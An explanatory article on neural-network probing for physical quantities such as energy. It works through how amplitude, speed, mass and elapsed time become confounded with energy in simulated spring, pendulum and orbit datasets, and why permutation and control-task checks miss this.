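# Confounded Physical Quantities in Neural Network Probing and Datasets That Separate Them

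## What a probe measures and why correlated quantities mislead it

Probing tests what information a neural network holds about a quantity it was not given directly, such as the energy of a moving object. Suppose a network has learned to predict the next positions and velocities of a mass on a spring from the earlier ones. A researcher trains a small readout, called a linear probe, on the numbers the network computes internally, and the probe predicts the system's energy almost perfectly. This does not show that the network has worked out energy, because every trajectory in the experiment used the same spring and the same mass. Energy then depends only on how far the mass swings, so a readout of the size of the swing could have scored as well or nearly as well.

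Apart from its single spring, the example follows a real experiment. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on 5,000 simulated series of 65 time steps each, with position and velocity as input and the next position and velocity as output. They varied the frequency of the oscillation from series to series, whereas the example keeps it fixed.

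Kinetic energy is the energy an object has because it is moving. Potential energy is energy stored in an arrangement of things, here in the stretched or squeezed spring. Total energy is the sum of the two, and without friction it stays constant as each converts into the other. Amplitude is the mass's greatest distance from its resting point, and momentum is mass times velocity. *Mastering high-dimensional dynamics with Hamiltonian neural networks* (2020) gives the total energy of a mass on a spring as p²/2m + kq²/2, where p is momentum, m is mass, q is displacement and k is the spring's stiffness. At the far end of a swing p is zero, so the total energy equals half the stiffness times the squared amplitude.

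### From a simulated trajectory to a score

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In the transformers that Kantamneni and colleagues trained, each list had between 2 and 32 entries; in large models it has hundreds or thousands.

A probe takes such a list and predicts one known quantity, the target. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, so its prediction is w·h + b, where h is the activations, w the weights and b the constant. The weights start out arbitrary, and fitting adjusts them until the predictions are as close as possible to the true values. The network does not change during fitting, so researchers call it frozen.

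*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of trained networks, also covers probes that go beyond a weighted sum by adding nonlinear layers. A probe this flexible may compute the quantity itself. Given activations that hold only position and velocity, it could square both, weight them and add them, and its success at predicting energy would then reveal more about the probe than about the network. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) say they rely mainly on linear probes for this reason, since they want to read what is already available in the activations. This is a good reason, but linear probes don't help with the single spring, because a weighted sum can pick up amplitude as easily as energy.

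The whole experiment runs in a fixed order. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, describe a typical version.

1. The researcher chooses physical constants and starting conditions and simulates the motion in small time steps. Liao and Cao use steps of 0.02 time units and check that numerical error barely moves the energy over a run.
2. A formula gives the target at every step. The simulator's state is known exactly, so the labels are too.
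3. The frozen network processes the trajectories, and the researcher stores its activations beside the target's value at the same moment. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses the same pairing for networks that control robots: every time step of every trajectory contributes one row to the probe's dataset, made up of the activations at each layer and the value to predict.
4. The researcher sets some rows aside and fits the probe on the others. Liao and Cao first rescale each activation to a common spread. They then use ridge regression, an ordinary linear fit with a penalty on large weights, and repeat the fit five times so that each fifth of the data serves once as the part set aside.
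5. The probe predicts the target on the rows it has not seen, and the quality of those predictions is the held-out score. Liao and Cao select the layer where the probe does best.

The usual score for a quantity like energy is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from guessing the average every time. If five held-out rows have energies of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 joules and a probe misses each by half a joule, its squared errors add up to 1.25, those of the constant guess of 3 add up to 10, and R² is about 0.88. Perfect predictions score 1, the constant guess scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

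R² therefore depends on the spread of the test data as much as on the size of the errors. If the five energies had been 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 joules, the same half-joule errors would have given an R² of about −2.1. In the extreme case where the true value is the same in every row, R² has no finite value, according to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a widely used routine for calculating it.

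That extreme case is normal in frictionless systems, where total energy is constant along each trajectory. All the variance an energy probe has to explain is between trajectories, so the probe only has to get their order and spacing right. It can do this using any quantity that stays constant within a trajectory and increases with energy across trajectories. Bao (2026) makes a related point about a single frictionless pendulum in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*. Energy is essentially the only informative number that is constant along each of the pendulum's trajectories and different between them, so almost any internal state that retains the angle and angular velocity can support a readout that correlates with energy.

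### Targets and proxies

A proxy is a quantity correlated with the target that a probe could read instead. Two quantities are confounded in a dataset when they vary together, so that nobody can tell a probe's success on one from success on the other. Confounding is a property of the dataset. For example, energy and amplitude are confounded when the dataset has only one spring and one mass. If it includes springs of different stiffness, two trajectories can have the same amplitude but different energies.

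A linear probe can score highly even when the correlated quantities are not linearly related. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so a probe that predicts energy from amplitude alone makes small systematic errors. If the amplitudes in the dataset are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the best linear prediction reaches an R² of 0.94. If some linear combination of activations tracks the square of the amplitude, the R² is 1.

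Held-out data do not reveal that a probe has substituted amplitude for energy. They come from the same simulator with the same spring, so amplitude predicts energy as well there as it did in the training data. An ordinary held-out score guards against a different fault, memorisation of the training rows.

The same difficulty arises in work on language. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that classifies the current word as a noun, a verb or another grammatical category. Because many words occur almost exclusively in one category, the probe may be identifying the word and getting its category as a by-product. Some words do switch category, which helps separate the two, but in a simulation with one spring, energy and amplitude never vary independently across trajectories.

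### Three claims that a high score can suggest

The weakest claim is that the target is decodable, meaning that a probe of a stated kind can predict it from the activations. Liao and Cao call a quantity decodable at a layer, to within a tolerance ε, if some choice of weights reaches a cross-validated R² of at least 1 − ε. In the spring experiment, energy is decodable even if the probe is reading amplitude.

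The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that when a probe has found a correlated feature z* instead of the intended feature z, the activations still carry information about z, but only indirectly. It compares this to the visual cortex, where neurons respond directly to patterns on the retina and the brain nevertheless treats the signal as information about objects. The argument is a sound defence of decodability, but it helps less with predicting what the activations will do when the spring is stiffer, because the indirect information is only good while the correlation holds.

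A stronger claim is that the network represents the target and not a proxy. For energy, this means that some pattern in the activations must follow energy even when amplitude alone does not determine it. Doubling the stiffness at fixed amplitude doubles the energy, so a readout that follows energy should double, while one that follows amplitude should not change. The one-spring dataset cannot be used for this test because its stiffness is fixed. Energy is then a constant multiple of the squared amplitude in every row, so even an R² of exactly 1 does not show which of the two the activations represent.

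A low score alone does not show that the network lacks the information. The target may be encoded in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, so *Representation in large language models* recommends trying several kinds of probe before concluding that information is absent.

The third claim is that the network uses the target to compute its output. Activations can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as leftovers of earlier processing, which no later layer uses. Liao and Cao call a quantity "deployed" only if the output depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and measuring what happens to the output.

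A successful intervention does not show which quantity the network represents while the quantities are confounded. Suppose the probe's weights track amplitude instead of energy. Overwriting that part of the activations with the value from a wider swing may well change the predicted motion, since the size of the swing affects where the mass goes next, and the researcher will attribute the change to energy. Most of what follows therefore concerns the second claim, which has to be tested on data in which the target and its proxies are not correlated.

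### The network's data and the probe's data

Every probing experiment involves two datasets. *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method by Belinkov (2021), uses separate notation for the original dataset, on which the network learned its task, and the probing dataset, on which the researcher fits and scores the probe. The reported score depends on both, and correlations in the two have different effects.

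Correlations in the training data shape what a network learns. If the data cover only one spring, nothing in training pushes the network to represent energy and amplitude separately, and a single internal pattern can stand in for either. Training is also likely to favour whichever correlated feature is easier to compute. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), on image-processing networks, explains that training rewards any feature that lowers the error, including one that merely accompanies the relevant feature, and that networks tend to learn simple features even when others are more informative. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses this tendency mathematically for a two-layer network learning a rule that holds when exactly one of two inputs is true, from data that also contain a simpler feature correlated with the answer. Both works concern classification,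 so applying their findings to networks that predict motion is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

Correlations in the probe's data affect only the probe. They determine which weighted sums of activations earn a high score, whatever the network has or has not learned. A network trained on a thousand different springs might keep energy and amplitude cleanly separate, and a researcher who then fits the probe on trajectories from one spring would have no means of noticing. With the mass held constant, the possible combinations are these:

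| Network trained on | Probe fitted and scored on | What the score for energy can show |
|---|---|---|
| One spring | One spring | Energy or amplitude is decodable, with no way to say which |
| Many springs | One spring | The same, even if the network does keep the two apart |
| One spring | Many springs | The probe has to separate the two, but the network is processing springs it never met, and a low score may reflect only that |
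| Many springs | Many springs | Energy and amplitude predict different values, provided that the stiffer springs did not also get systematically smaller or larger swings |

In small studies, one simulator often supplies both the network's training data and the probe's data. Bao trained a video-predicting network on 204 pendulum trajectories and kept 52 others from the same collection for the analysis, so both sets contained the correlations imposed by the single pendulum. With large pretrained networks, the two datasets usually have little in common. Joseph and colleagues fitted motion probes to pretrained video networks using purpose-made clips of a single ball, whose speed and acceleration they controlled. Researchers can remove correlations from the probe's data this way, but not from the footage the network learned from, and they may not know what correlations that footage contains.

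A researcher can find out how much the training data contribute only by changing them and retraining the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) does this for language, using training sets in which a chosen property has the same value in every example. The property then cannot help the network with its task, so if a probe still recovers it, the reason cannot be that it was useful for that task. The equivalent for the spring would be to train one network on a single stiffness and another on many, then fit the same kind of probe to both on the same varied trajectories.

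## How the laws of motion tie energy to amplitude, speed, mass and time

Giving each trajectory its own spring stops energy from being a constant multiple of the squared amplitude, but it doesn't make the two independent. How closely they vary together depends on the equations of motion and on the researcher's choices, such as parameter ranges and run length. A mass on a spring is simple enough to work out by hand, and the results carry over with small changes to pendulums, projectiles and orbits.

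### One spring and one mass

A spring of stiffness k pulls a displaced mass back with a force −kx, so Newton's law reads mẍ = −kx, where ẍ is the acceleration. The solution is x(t) = A cos(ω₀t + φ). Here A is the amplitude, φ sets the point in the swing at which the clock starts, and ω₀ = √(k/m) is the frequency in radians per second. The velocity is −ω₀A sin(ω₀t + φ), so the maximum speed v equals ω₀A. When Morin (2023), in *Oscillations*, puts the position and velocity into the formula for total energy, the squared sine and cosine add up to 1 and time drops out. This leaves

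E = ½kA² = ½mv².

The first form is the energy at the far end of the swing, and the second is the energy at the midpoint, where the spring is slack. A stiffness of 8 newtons per metre and a mass of 2 kilograms give a frequency of 2 radians per second. An amplitude of half a metre then gives a maximum speed of 1 metre per second and an energy of 1 joule. Doubling the amplitude doubles the maximum speed and quadruples the energy.

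When the spring constant k and mass m are fixed, energy, amplitude and maximum speed each determine the other two, so a sufficiently flexible readout can calculate all three from any one of them. The period, 2π√(m/k), does not depend on amplitude, so for a given spring and mass it carries no information about energy.

### Drawing the parameters independently

The obvious remedy is to draw stiffness and amplitude independently for each trajectory. It helps less than one might expect, because energy is still calculated from amplitude. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

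log E = log ½ + log k + 2 log A.

Write σ_k and σ_A for the standard deviations of log k and log A. If the two vary independently, the variance of log E is σ_k² + 4σ_A² and its covariance with log A is 2σ_A². The correlation is therefore

corr(log E, log A) = 2σ_A / √(σ_k² + 4σ_A²).

When log A and log k vary independently with equal spread, log E has a correlation of 2/√5, or about 0.89, with log A and only 1/√5, or about 0.45, with log k. The correlation with log A is higher because energy depends on the square of the amplitude A.

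Widening the range of stiffness only slowly weakens the tie between energy and amplitude. If amplitude and stiffness each cover a twofold range and are log-uniform, meaning evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the correlation between log energy and log amplitude is 0.89. With the same amplitudes, lowering it to 0.5 takes an elevenfold range of stiffness, and lowering it to 0.1 takes an almost millionfold range, at which point energy depends almost entirely on stiffness. In this design, the squares of log energy's correlations with log amplitude and log stiffness always add up to 1, so changing the ranges only moves the tie from one to the other. Removing it requires choosing the parameters jointly when designing the dataset.

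Quantities that the researcher did not sample directly can correlate even more strongly with energy. The maximum speed, A√(k/m), depends on both stiffness and amplitude, which determine the energy. If mass also varies, independently and with the same logarithmic spread as stiffness and amplitude, the logarithm of maximum speed correlates with log E at about 0.91. Mass itself is uncorrelated with energy here, since ½kA² does not contain it.

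That last result depends on how the simulation starts. Suppose the researcher kicks the mass at the midpoint instead of pulling it aside, and samples the maximum speed v, the mass m and the stiffness. Energy is then ½mv². It correlates with mass at 0.45, not at all with stiffness, and at 0.91 with amplitude, which now follows from the sampled values. Two datasets of the same physical system can therefore have different confounds because one simulator sets the starting position and the other sets the starting speed.

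### Elapsed time

Without friction, total energy never changes during a run, so elapsed time cannot predict it unless the length of the run varies with energy. Friction changes that. Kantamneni and colleagues write the damped oscillator as ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0, where γ is the damping rate. As long as γ is smaller than ω₀, the mass keeps swinging and its swings shrink in proportion to e^(−γt). Energy goes with the square of the swing, so

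log E(t) ≈ log E(0) − 2γt,

with natural logarithms. (In Morin's chapter γ stands for twice this rate, and the factor of 2 disappears from the formula.) The relation is approximate because friction removes energy at a rate proportional to the squared speed. The loss is fastest at the midpoint and pauses at each turning point, which makes the energy wobble around the exponential curve by a fraction of roughly γ/ω₀.

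How strong a correlation this produces depends on how much energy is lost during the run compared with how much the starting energies differ. Let every trajectory have the same damping rate and last for a time T with γT = 1, so that the swings end at 37% of their original size and the energy at about 14%. Let the starting energies be log-uniform over a fourfold range, and sample the frames evenly in time. The loss term 2γt is then spread evenly over an interval of width 2, and log E(0) over one of width log 4, about 1.39. An evenly spread quantity has a variance of its width squared divided by 12, and the twelfths cancel:

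corr(log E, t) = −2 / √(2² + 1.39²) ≈ −0.82.

Elapsed time alone would account for about two thirds of the variance in log energy. Replacing 2 by 2γT and 1.39 by the logarithm of the range of starting energies gives the general formula. With γT = 0.1, the correlation between time and log energy weakens to −0.14. With γT = 1 but a hundredfold range of starting energies, it is −0.40.

In published settings, γT can be well above 1. Kantamneni and colleagues cut their damped-oscillator series from 65 time steps to 32 and shortened the steps to keep the motion from dying away too fast. They also let the damping rate range up to ω₀. For the series that still oscillate, these choices imply a median γT of about 2.8, at which the energy falls by a factor of roughly 270 between the first step and the last.

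A network can exploit this without being given time as an input. In *AI Poincaré 2.0*, a method for finding conserved quantities from equations of motion, Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark (2022) plot the damped oscillator as a point in a plane of position and momentum. The point spirals inward, and a combination of its angle and the logarithm of its distance from the centre stays constant. The number of swings therefore determines what fraction of the starting energy has been lost.

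### What the input reveals about mass

With friction, the equation for the spring is mẍ + bẋ + kx = 0, where b is the strength of the friction. If m, b and k are all multiplied by ten, the factor cancels, so the mass moves exactly as before but has ten times the energy. The 2-kilogram mass on the spring of 8 newtons per metre had 1 joule at an amplitude of half a metre. A 20-kilogram mass on a spring of 80 newtons per metre moves identically and has 10 joules. A network given only positions cannot distinguish the two, regardless of its size or training time.

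Positions determine the energy per unit mass, E/m = ½ω₀²A² = ½v², but not the energy itself, because the mass can't be determined from the motion. Many simulations set the mass to 1, as Liao and Cao do by default for their mechanical systems, which makes energy and energy per unit mass equal in every row. The oscillator equation of Kantamneni and colleagues includes only ω₀, not mass and stiffness separately.

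Varying the mass only partly separates energy from frequency and amplitude. If a researcher draws k, m and A independently with equal logarithmic spreads, a high frequency suggests a stiff spring as well as a light mass. The best linear prediction of log energy from log frequency and log amplitude then explains 90% of its variance. This prediction depends on the ranges in the dataset, since frequency gives only the ratio of k to m. Scaling both by the same factor would change the energy but not the prediction.

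Motion often determines only a ratio or product of physical quantities, not their individual values. *How Much Geometry Does Newtonian Dynamics Fix? (2026)*, a theoretical work on the foundations of mechanics, argues that motion fixes only the ratios between masses, and that assigning an absolute mass requires choosing a standard body. *Trajectory Synthesis for Fisher Information Maximization (2017)*, which concerns choosing motions that make parameters easy to estimate, includes the example of a cart carrying a two-link pendulum with frictionless joints. No choice of motion allows the masses of the links to be estimated independently, because scaling them together leaves the fit equally good. Friction and gravity can be confounded too. An object sliding to a stop on a level surface slows at the rate μg, the friction coefficient times the strength of gravity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026)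 point out in *PhysResponse* that the deceleration reveals only this product, so they have to hold friction at a known value to estimate gravity from a generated video.

Video adds a second unknown, the scale of length. *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can recover when the type of equation is known but the coordinate has to be learned from pixels. For the damped spring, the observer can recover the damping and frequency coefficients, but the coordinate can be stretched by any factor λ and still satisfy the equation. Amplitude is then in arbitrary units, and energy per unit mass is known only up to a factor of λ², unless a length in the scene is known.

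Mass can be determined only if something in the data depends on it differently from the spring's motion, such as the response to a known force. If a steady force of 1 newton shifts the resting point by 12.5 centimetres, the stiffness is 8 newtons per metre, and a frequency of 2 radians per second then gives a mass of 2 kilograms. Hanging the mass from the spring doesn't work because gravity pulls in proportion to mass, so the shift is g/ω₀², which the frequency already determines. Using the same spring for every trajectory also works, since its constant stiffness takes the place of the known force and the frequency then determines the mass. However, energy again becomes a constant multiple of the squared amplitude.

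When two bodies collide, their velocities change in inverse proportion to their masses, so a collision reveals how their masses compare. Suppose a ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 1-kilogram ball at rest, slows to 1 metre per second and sends the other off at 4. The first ball lost 2 metres per second while the second gained 4, so the first has a mass of 2 kilograms. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov et al., 2026) uses collisions to expose hidden mass in its test scenes for AI systems that predict physical events. A ball rolls down a ramp into a small tower whose geometry stays the same while its material changes, for example from wood to steel. The change in density alters the transfer of momentum and the way the tower collapses.

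A researcher can also state the mass, as an extra input or in a text prompt, but the network may not use it. Li and colleagues put values for gravity, friction and speed into the prompts of ten video generators, and the gravity they recovered from the generated motion barely followed the prompts. Within scenes, the rank correlation between prompted and recovered gravity ranged from −0.13 to +0.16, compared with +0.77 for simulated videos with the correct physics.

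Appearance is the least reliable cue. If all the balls in a dataset are made of the same material, mass grows with the cube of the radius, so anyone can estimate it by looking, and radius becomes a strong proxy for energy. When the logarithms of radius and speed vary independently with equal spread, the logarithm of kinetic energy correlates at 0.83 with that of radius and at 0.55 with that of speed. A readout of the ball's apparent size in the image would therefore predict energy better than a readout of its speed. Varying the density at fixed size, as in the tower scenes, removes this cue.

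### Pendulums, projectiles, orbits and collisions

A pendulum of mass m and length ℓ has energy mgℓ(1 − cos θ), where θ is the turning angle, the greatest angle it reaches, and potential energy is zero at the lowest point. Morin shows that mass cancels from the equation of motion, leaving a small-swing frequency of √(g/ℓ). For a single pendulum, the turning angle and the energy determine each other. Liao and Cao rely on this when they test whether their network can use its energy information, asking it for the turning angle, which they call an energy-equivalent. The equivalence holds for their single pendulum but would fail across pendulums of different lengths. Unlike the spring, a pendulum also slows down at large amplitudes. Its period is about 18% longer at a turning angle of 90 degrees than for small swings, so period becomes another proxy for energy.

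For a projectile without air resistance, the total energy is ½m times the squared launch speed, with potential energy measured from the launch point. Kinetic energy can depend on time even without dissipation. A body dropped from rest has speed gt after time t, so its kinetic energy grows with t² and, for a given mass and gravity, is the same at a given moment in every run.

In orbits, the relation between energy and speed can reverse. A planet of mass m circling a much heavier star of mass M at distance r has speed √(GM/r), where G is the gravitational constant, and total energy −GMm/2r. This energy equals −½m times the squared speed, so for a given m, a faster planet has less total energy. The equations in the paper by Liu and colleagues show that the planet's motion depends on GM alone, while its energy and angular momentum both scale with m, so the motion again doesn't reveal the planet's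 mass.

The table gives the main relations for each system. The third column lists the quantities that can serve as proxies for energy and, in brackets, what must stay fixed for them to do so.

| System | Energy | Proxies for energy | What positions in metres reveal | Role of elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, no friction | ½kA² = ½mv² | Amplitude (k); maximum speed (m) | Energy per unit mass | None for total energy |
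| Spring, light friction | about ½kA²e^(−2γt) | Current size of the swing (k) | Energy per unit mass | Log energy falls by 2γ per unit of time |
| Pendulum | mgℓ(1 − cos θ) | Turning angle; period at large swings (m, g and ℓ) | Energy per unit mass; angles alone give energy divided by mℓ² | None without friction |
| Projectile | ½m × launch speed² | Launch speed (m); peak height (m, g and launch angle) | Energy per unit mass | Kinetic energy of a dropped body grows as t² |
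| Planet around a heavy star | −GMm/2a, where a is half the orbit's long axis | Orbit size and period (M and m); speed on circular orbits, reversed (m) | Energy per unit mass | None for total energy |
| Two colliding bodies | Sum of ½m × speed² | Approach speed, with one body at rest (both masses) | The ratio of the masses; energy per unit of either mass | Kinetic energy drops at impact unless the collision is perfectly elastic |

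### Four kinds of tie

These ties differ in what it would take to break them, and they fall into four kinds.

Some of these relationships are identities. On a frictionless spring, energy per unit mass equals half the squared maximum speed, whatever the spring, mass or amplitude. No dataset from this system can separate the two quantities, because each determines the other, so the question of whether a network represents energy per unit mass "instead of" maximum speed has no answer there. It might have one in a system where the identity fails. With friction, for example, the current energy per unit mass falls below half the square of the maximum speed reached earlier in the run.

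Other quantities are tied only because the dataset holds a parameter fixed. Energy is exactly proportional to the squared amplitude when every trajectory has the same stiffness, and it equals energy per unit mass when every mass is 1. Within the dataset, these ties look like identities because the correlation is perfect up to numerical precision. Only their formulas distinguish them from identities, by including a parameter that the simulator could have varied.

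Even when the parameters vary, the ranges they are sampled from can leave physical quantities correlated. The correlation of 0.89 between log energy and log amplitude depends on the relative widths of these ranges, so the same simulator would produce a different value with different ranges. Such a dataset still contains trajectories with high energy but low amplitude, or the reverse, which researchers can use to separate the two quantities.

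The fourth kind comes from the observation window, the stretch of each trajectory that the data cover. Log energy and time correlate at −0.82 because the window is long enough for damping to remove most of the energy. Short windows cause a different problem, because different parameter values can fit the footage equally well. *Physics from Video* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proved that a single clip of at least two full periods is enough to recover the damping and frequency coefficients of an oscillator whose swings gradually shrink. The proof requires the mass to pass through the same positions at three or more different velocities. Shrinking swings meet this condition after enough passes, but a clip shorter than two periods may or may not, depending on where in the swing it begins. A frictionless oscillator passes each position at only two velocities, equal and opposite, so a single clip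 of it never meets the condition, however long it is.

All four kinds can occur in a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues studied which numerical method their transformers use, not energy, but their frictionless data illustrate the confounds a probe for energy would face. Energy per unit mass is half the squared maximum speed by identity, and it is the only energy defined in the data because the equation has no separate mass. Starting positions and velocities are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and frequencies from π/4 to 5π/4, all independently. These ranges imply that energy per unit mass correlates at about 0.50 with the squared amplitude and at about 0.70 with the squared starting position. Energy is also tied to time. Each time step is at most one period long, so higher-frequency oscillators tend to have shorter steps, and the logarithms of step length and frequency correlate at about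 −0.40. Higher-frequency oscillators also tend to have more energy, so the series that cover the longest times tend to have the least, although no friction acts on any of them.

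## How a probe scores well by reading the wrong quantity

Suppose a network's activations encode the amplitude of each swing and nothing else about the motion. A researcher draws stiffness and amplitude independently, with equal spread on a log scale, so log energy and log amplitude correlate at 0.89. The researcher then fits a linear probe for log energy, whose score can be calculated in advance.

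### The regression, step by step

Write y for the target, here log energy, and z for the proxy, here log amplitude. Fitting chooses the weight w and the constant b that make the average squared error of wz + b as small as possible. With bars for averages, the solution is

w = Cov(y, z) / Var(z), b = ȳ − w z̄.

The predictions then have a variance of w²Var(z). Dividing by Var(y) gives the share of the target's variance that they explain:

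R² = Cov(y, z)² / (Var(y) Var(z)) = corr(y, z)².

The exact correlation here is 2/√5, so R² is 0.80. The fitted weight is 2 because energy grows with the square of amplitude, and the constant includes the average log stiffness. In effect, the probe uses this average for every spring, so it underestimates the energy of stiff springs and overestimates that of soft ones.

A flexible probe can do better than a straight line. Its best prediction from z is the conditional mean E[y|z], the average target among trajectories that share a value of the proxy. The variance of y splits into the variance of these averages and the average variance left around them, and no function of z can reduce the second part. The ceiling for any probe that reads only z is therefore

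R²max = Var(E[y|z]) / Var(y).

The ceiling is never below the squared correlation, and the two are equal when the conditional mean is a straight line, as it is for the logarithms above. For energy itself, with stiffness and amplitude each log-uniform over a twofold range, a linear readout of amplitude scores 0.766 and the ceiling is 0.772, so a more flexible probe can gain at most 0.006. The gain is much larger for kinetic energy at fixed mass, with velocities spread evenly between −1 and 1. Leftward and rightward motion at the same speed have the same energy, so a linear readout of velocity scores 0, while a flexible probe can square the velocity and score 1.

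The ceiling matters for linear probes too, since earlier layers may already have squared or multiplied the proxy.

### Combining weak proxies

Activations usually encode several proxies at once, and the fit weights them jointly. The table gives the best linear R² for log energy when stiffness, mass and amplitude vary independently and their logarithms have equal spread. The fit uses the logarithm of every quantity.

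| Quantities the probe can read | R² for log energy |
|---|---|
| Mass | 0 |
| Frequency | 0.10 |
| Stiffness | 0.20 |
| Amplitude | 0.80 |
| Maximum speed | 0.83 |
| Frequency and amplitude | 0.90 |
| Mass and maximum speed | 1.00 |

When proxies do not correlate with each other, their squared correlations with the target add up, so frequency and amplitude together reach an R² of 0.90. Mass has no correlation with energy in this dataset, so a researcher who screens possible proxies one at a time would discard it. But adding mass to maximum speed raises R² from 0.83 to 1, because the two together determine the energy.

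Many weak proxies together can predict the target as well as one strong proxy. If n proxies each correlate with the target at r and with one another at ρ, their best linear combination has an R² of nr² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten proxies with r = 0.3 give an R² of 0.90 if ρ = 0, but only 0.24 if ρ = 0.3.

### What the usual controls rule out

In a permutation control, the researcher shuffles the target values across trajectories and refits the probe. Shuffling the energies breaks their relationship with amplitude as well as with the activations. A probe that reads only amplitude scores 0.80 on the real energies and about 0 on the shuffled ones. A probe that reads energy also falls to about 0, so the control cannot distinguish the two. It does catch scores that arise by chance, for example because the activations outnumber the trajectories. It also catches the bias from picking the best of many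 layers, if the researcher repeats the selection after each shuffle.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, use a version of this control on three world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. Their control probe receives the true simulator state instead of activations and trains on shuffled targets. The real probes' errors are mostly 0–7% of the control's error for position and 3–22% for velocity. These results show that the activations carry information about velocity, but they would look the same if part of that information came through a correlated variable. The study's main probing result is that probes decode velocity less accurately when the networks receive images instead of the exact state. Confounding normally inflates scores, so it probably doesn't explain this drop in accuracy.

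Shuffling labels can also preserve a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a state from step-by-step reasoning into a language model will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict success from position. The study therefore shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success intact. The real probes still beat these controls in all 50 main comparisons, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other (guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1).

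The equivalent test for the spring is to shuffle energies among trajectories of nearly equal amplitude. With a single spring, these energies are also nearly equal, so the score stays almost as high after shuffling, which shows that the probe could be reading amplitude instead of energy.

Control tasks test a probe's capacity to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary a random grammatical label, the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

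A probe can be highly selective and still read the wrong quantity. Random labels have no relation to amplitude, so a probe that reads amplitude does badly on the control task and well on energy. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, but this claim is too strong when quantities are confounded.

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of the score depends on training. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so a probe can often still read position, speed and amplitude. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. In their simulation of a two-number state, a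 random network about 100 units wide was enough for a linear probe to reach an R² of nearly 1.

Bao ran this control for energy on the pendulum. The method searches a network's internal state for a polynomial that stays constant along each trajectory, without using energy labels, and then compares the result with the true energy. The correlations were between 0.967 and 0.975 in three trained networks and between 0.17 and 0.91 in six untrained ones. Four of the six untrained networks passed the threshold of 0.7 that Bao had carried over from earlier work. Training made the correlation higher and much more consistent, but an untrained network can also reach 0.9.

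In one chemistry study, training the network barely changed the probe scores. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed a network that assembles molecules step by step for eleven chemical properties. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. Shuffling the labels reduced the probes to chance, so all eleven properties would have passed if the permutation control had been the only check.

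If a probe scores higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, training made something easier to read. That could be energy, but a network that learned to represent amplitude more cleanly would produce the same kind of gap. Combining several of these controls, as *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) does for a video generator, rules out more explanations but not this one.

### The proxy baseline

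These controls do not include a prediction of the target from the proxies alone, without the network. This prediction, called the proxy baseline, lets a researcher measure the ceilings above on any dataset.

1. List every quantity that could stand in for the target, using the equations of motion and the way the simulator samples its parameters. For energy, the list includes amplitude, maximum speed, frequency, mass and elapsed time. Quantities that do not correlate with energy by themselves belong on it too, as mass does above.
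2. Calculate these quantities for every row from the simulator's state, and add their squares, products and logarithms, because the network's layers may have formed similar combinations.
3. Fit the same family of probe to this list as to the activations. A second, more flexible model gives an estimate of the ceiling.
4. Give both probes the same tuning, including the choice of penalty on large weights.
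5. Score both on the same held-out trajectories and report the two numbers side by side.

Using the same fixed penalty for a probe and its baseline can distort the comparison between them. Kutluozen and colleagues probed an image network for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. With a fixed penalty, the probe reached an R² of 0.88 on the trained network and only 0.33 on an untrained copy. The penalty constrained the probe more on the untrained copy, whose activations varied less. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained copy's score rose to 0.66. The same error can affect a proxy baseline, because its inputs, such as amplitude in metres and frequency in radians per second, can differ in scale by orders of magnitude.

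The way molecules are split into training and test sets also affects the comparison. A S and colleagues ran a proxy baseline on standard chemical descriptors, such as atom counts and structural fingerprints. When they split the molecules at random, the network's activations beat the descriptors by at most 0.036 on any of the eleven properties and did worse on four. For drug-likeness, the descriptors led by 0.026. The researchers then held out whole families of molecules that share a core structure. The descriptors' score for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568, while the activations' score hardly changed, so the activations now led by 0.019. Scoring the descriptors on one split and the activations on the other could therefore have favored either one.

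They also removed any descriptor that directly defined the property in question, so that the baseline could not simply calculate the property from it. That made sense for their purpose, but for energy on a single spring, removing amplitude would be a mistake. The baseline reaches an R² of 1 there because the dataset does not separate energy from amplitude, and the researcher needs to know that.

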